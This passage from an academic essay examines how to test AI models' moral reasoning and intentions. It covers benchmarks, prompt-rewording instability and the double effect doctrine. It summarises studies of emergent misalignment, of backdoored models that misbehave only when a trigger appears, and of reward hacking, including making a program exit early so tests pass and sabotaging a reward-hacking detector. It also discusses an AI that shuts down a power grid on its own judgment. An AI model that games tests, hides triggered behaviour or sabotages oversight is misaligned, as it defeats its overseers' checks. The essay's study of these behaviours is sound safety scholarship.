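| What the criteria concern | Average share satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
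|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Weighing the considerations logically | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

The models seem much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. But the benchmark counts a negative criterion as satisfied whenever the model doesn't do what the criterion describes, so a model can earn some of these points by writing very little.

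Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the low scores come largely from the benchmark. They asked models to write criteria for 100 of the cases, as the philosophers had done. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria captured 89.0 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists, while its ordinary answers scored 70.9. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's instructions by being too specific. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

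The objection to the original criteria is convincing, but the new scores are weak evidence of good judgement. A more general criterion is easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise. On the rewritten benchmark, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Since their scores are so close, the benchmark probably measures whether a model knows which considerations people usually mention. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

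*MoReBench* can't settle this either, although it scores a model's reasoning. For many commercial models, the researchers could read only a summary of that reasoning. Models whose reasoning scored well also didn't reliably give better final answers. The correlation between the two scores was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant. Models sometimes leave out what changed their answers, so a model could discuss a patient's needs thoroughly and still base its decision on her place in the list.

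In a separate set of 150 cases, Chiu and colleagues instructed models to reason within a particular moral theory. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kant's ethics, 64.8 on Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics. The same model can therefore produce Kantian arguments in one conversation and utilitarian ones in the next. Kant's shopkeepers differ in the principle they act on, and a model's ability to state Kant's principle on request does not show that the model acts on it.

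### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural dilemma generation for evaluating moral reasoning in humans and language models*, tested the distinction behind double effect. They used a language model to turn causal diagrams into stories, which let them change one part of a dilemma while keeping the rest the same. They wrote eight versions of each of 50 scenarios, 400 in all, by varying whether the harm was a necessary means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act.

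People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 then judged how permissible the agent's choice was and whether the agent had intended the harm. People and both models rated harm as less permissible, and as more intended, when it was a means than when it was a side effect. Even these models, which are now old, reproduced the pattern that the doctrine of double effect is supposed to explain.

This is evidence about how models judge other agents. GPT-4 read a story that included the relevant causal facts and rated someone else's choice. A model could rate every choice correctly and still use harm as a means when it acts, just as a fraudster may know exactly what counts as fraud. The test also doesn't isolate intention, because the researchers changed the causal structure of the story. To isolate it, an evaluator would have to describe the same raid twice and change only the pilot's aim.

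### When rewording changes the verdict

Before trusting a model to act well in a new situation, a checker needs to know at least that the model treats the same situation the same way twice. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this with three scripted decisions. In the first, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for approval before intervening. In the second, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a bank's agent must decide whether to answer a question about data directly or send a link.

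The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and combined each version with five levels of seriousness, such as a higher price for the elderly customer. They ran each combination 100 times on nine models. Every model had at least one level of seriousness at which rewording alone changed how often it took an action by 46 percentage points or more. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points, meaning it almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another.

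The models also responded to relevant facts. Claude Sonnet recommended the plan 96 per cent of the time when the price was a trivial fee, but only 2 per cent when it was half the customer's pension. In other tests, it was too rigid. It firmly preferred to tell the bank's customer about the data policy, and continued to do so after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked for the link.

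Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents may not be the kind of thing that can be aligned, or made to follow human values. Three scripted scenarios are too little evidence for that claim. The researchers chose dilemmas with two defensible options, where a slight influence is most likely to tip the decision, and they have no human results for comparison. Companies have since released newer models. But related findings make the instability hard to dismiss. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models did worse than people when the relevant facts were buried in irrelevant detail. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in general terms barely predicted how they judged concrete cases.

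This instability also weakens counterfactual tests of intention. If a harmless rewording can reverse a decision, a single changed reply, like those Ward and colleagues got from GPT-4, is very weak evidence of an aim. An inspector would have to write many versions of the prompt in which the outcome is certain and many in which it is not, then compare the average responses. Even then, a model that reversed its decision from one wording to the next might not have a stable aim.

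### The same act with a different reason in training

If aims help to predict conduct, as Scanlon accepts, a model trained on a behaviour with a good purpose should act differently in other situations from one trained on the same behaviour with a bad purpose. Two experiments from 2025 come close to testing this.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave what they called misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure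 code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, for example by making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. The researchers taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

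The researchers then added a line to the instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and repeated the training. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

In both cases, an inspector who looked only at the flawed code or the rate of cheating would have seen no difference between the safer model and the more dangerous one. She would have learned more from the training records, which a company can keep and an outsider can ask to see. Further tests might not have helped. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and these models gave misaligned answers only when it was present. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could have questioned them at length without seeing any misaligned answers.

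The experiments may not show anything about intention, because the acts they compare also differ in other ways. A customer who is slipped flawed code gets something dangerous without knowing it, unlike a teacher who asked for it. So even someone who thinks intention is irrelevant to permissibility can say that only slipping the code to the customer is wrong. The two bomber pilots, by contrast, fly the same raid in the same circumstances and differ only in their intentions.

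The two models' conduct is more nearly the same in the reward-hacking experiment, but they differ in whether cheating was permitted and may not differ in their aim. Neither model would apparently have any reason to cheat if the tests were certain to pass anyway, so a counterfactual test would probably conclude that both aimed to make the tests pass. The models still behaved differently elsewhere, so this shared aim did not predict their conduct.

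Someone who follows Anscombe could answer that the aims differ under a wider description, since one model is doing what its instructions allow and the other is cheating. Another explanation, which doesn't involve aims, is that models learn from text in which people who cheat or plant security flaws often do other bad things too. Training a model to cheat may therefore make the other bad behaviour more likely, and a line saying that the cheating is allowed may break the association. The published rates fit either explanation. For an inspector who wants to predict behaviour, which explanation is right matters less than the finding that the way training presents an act can affect what the model does later.

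### Acting rightly without the right reasons

Some philosophers think no test could show a machine to be morally acceptable. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make this argument about weapons that choose their own targets. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and enlists when his country happens to be fighting a just war against them. Even if he kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill, something seems wrong with sending him. They think the same of a sociopath who kills lawfully but is unmoved by any moral reason. They think a machine is in a similar position because it can't act for reasons at all.

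The sociopath is a better model than the racist for a machine without reasons, because the racist has a wrongful reason. As McMahan pointed out in reply to Scanlon, double effect rules out only wrongful aims. Part of the worry about the sociopath, though, is that he might commit a crime as soon as he could get away with it. If we could be sure that he never would, the remaining objection would be to his character, and it is hard to see why the people he might endanger should care about that.

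Suppose a well-motivated pilot would kill 20 bystanders while destroying a target, and a machine would kill five. The objection gives us a reason to send the pilot, who would act for the right reasons, but 15 more people would die if we did. In McMahan's example, a commander is permitted to send the badly motivated pilot, which suggests that motives seldom matter enough to outweigh 15 deaths when we are choosing whom to send.

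Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, thinks a future machine could act for reasons. In his view, it could have beliefs that play the same role as ours, whether or not it was conscious, and could come to accept moral rules because it understood the reasons for them. Allen and colleagues had written that the ultimate aim was to build a "morally praiseworthy agent", but Podschwadek argues that a machine deserves praise for following a rule only if it could have rejected the rule after thinking about it. Such a machine might notice that our moral rules are incomplete or inconsistent, and stop following them.

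An engineer who wants reliable behaviour therefore has a reason not to build what Purves and colleagues say machines lack. A machine with rules it can't question may act rightly without deserving any credit, but reliability seems to matter more than moral credit when the machine allocates hospital beds.

### A moral machine can still be dangerous

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that moral behaviour is not always safe, so a machine verified to follow a respectable moral theory could still be unsafe. Deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and constraints and not only by results, look promising for AI because they are popular, put great weight on avoiding harm, and seem easier to program than some of their rivals. D'Alessandro argues that advanced systems following standard versions of these theories nevertheless need not be especially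 safe, and that we should prefer safety when it conflicts with morality.

Suppose that an AI system runs a country's electricity grid. It concludes that a computer virus is about to destroy the grid and that shutting the grid down for a week would stop the virus. It expects the blackout to kill 10,000 people and the loss of the grid to kill 100,000. It doesn't want anyone to die and it isn't using the deaths as a means, so the doctrine of double effect seems to permit the shutdown. If the system is wrong about the virus, the shutdown kills 10,000 people without saving anyone, even though the system's intentions were faultless.

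Other deontological principles can lead to stranger conclusions. Some philosophers think it is much harder to justify harming people without their consent than to justify not benefiting them. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin uses this idea to argue that having children is morally problematic, because every life includes serious harms the child never agreed to. A person who accepts this argument might decide not to have children, but a very powerful AI system that accepted it might try to prevent other people from having them.

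A deontologist can reply that the theory also forbids the AI system to do this. People have rights over their own bodies, and most deontologists think it is wrong to violate those rights even to prevent a greater number of similar wrongs. This is a good answer to the worry about children, if the system has also learned that part of the theory. It doesn't help much with the electricity grid, because the deaths in the blackout are a side effect, the kind of harm that the doctrine of double effect most readily permits.

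Another reply is that a moral theory doesn't have to be the only constraint on a machine. A developer could train the system never to intend harm and also forbid it to shut down the grid without a human operator's approval. But anyone who replies this way accepts D'Alessandro's main point, since the approval rule would apply even when the moral theory permitted the shutdown. The rule could also delay a justified shutdown, because the operator may be asleep when the warning about the virus is correct. It is still much easier to verify than a rule about intentions, because an inspector can compare the grid's switching records with the operator's approvals without knowing what the system intended.
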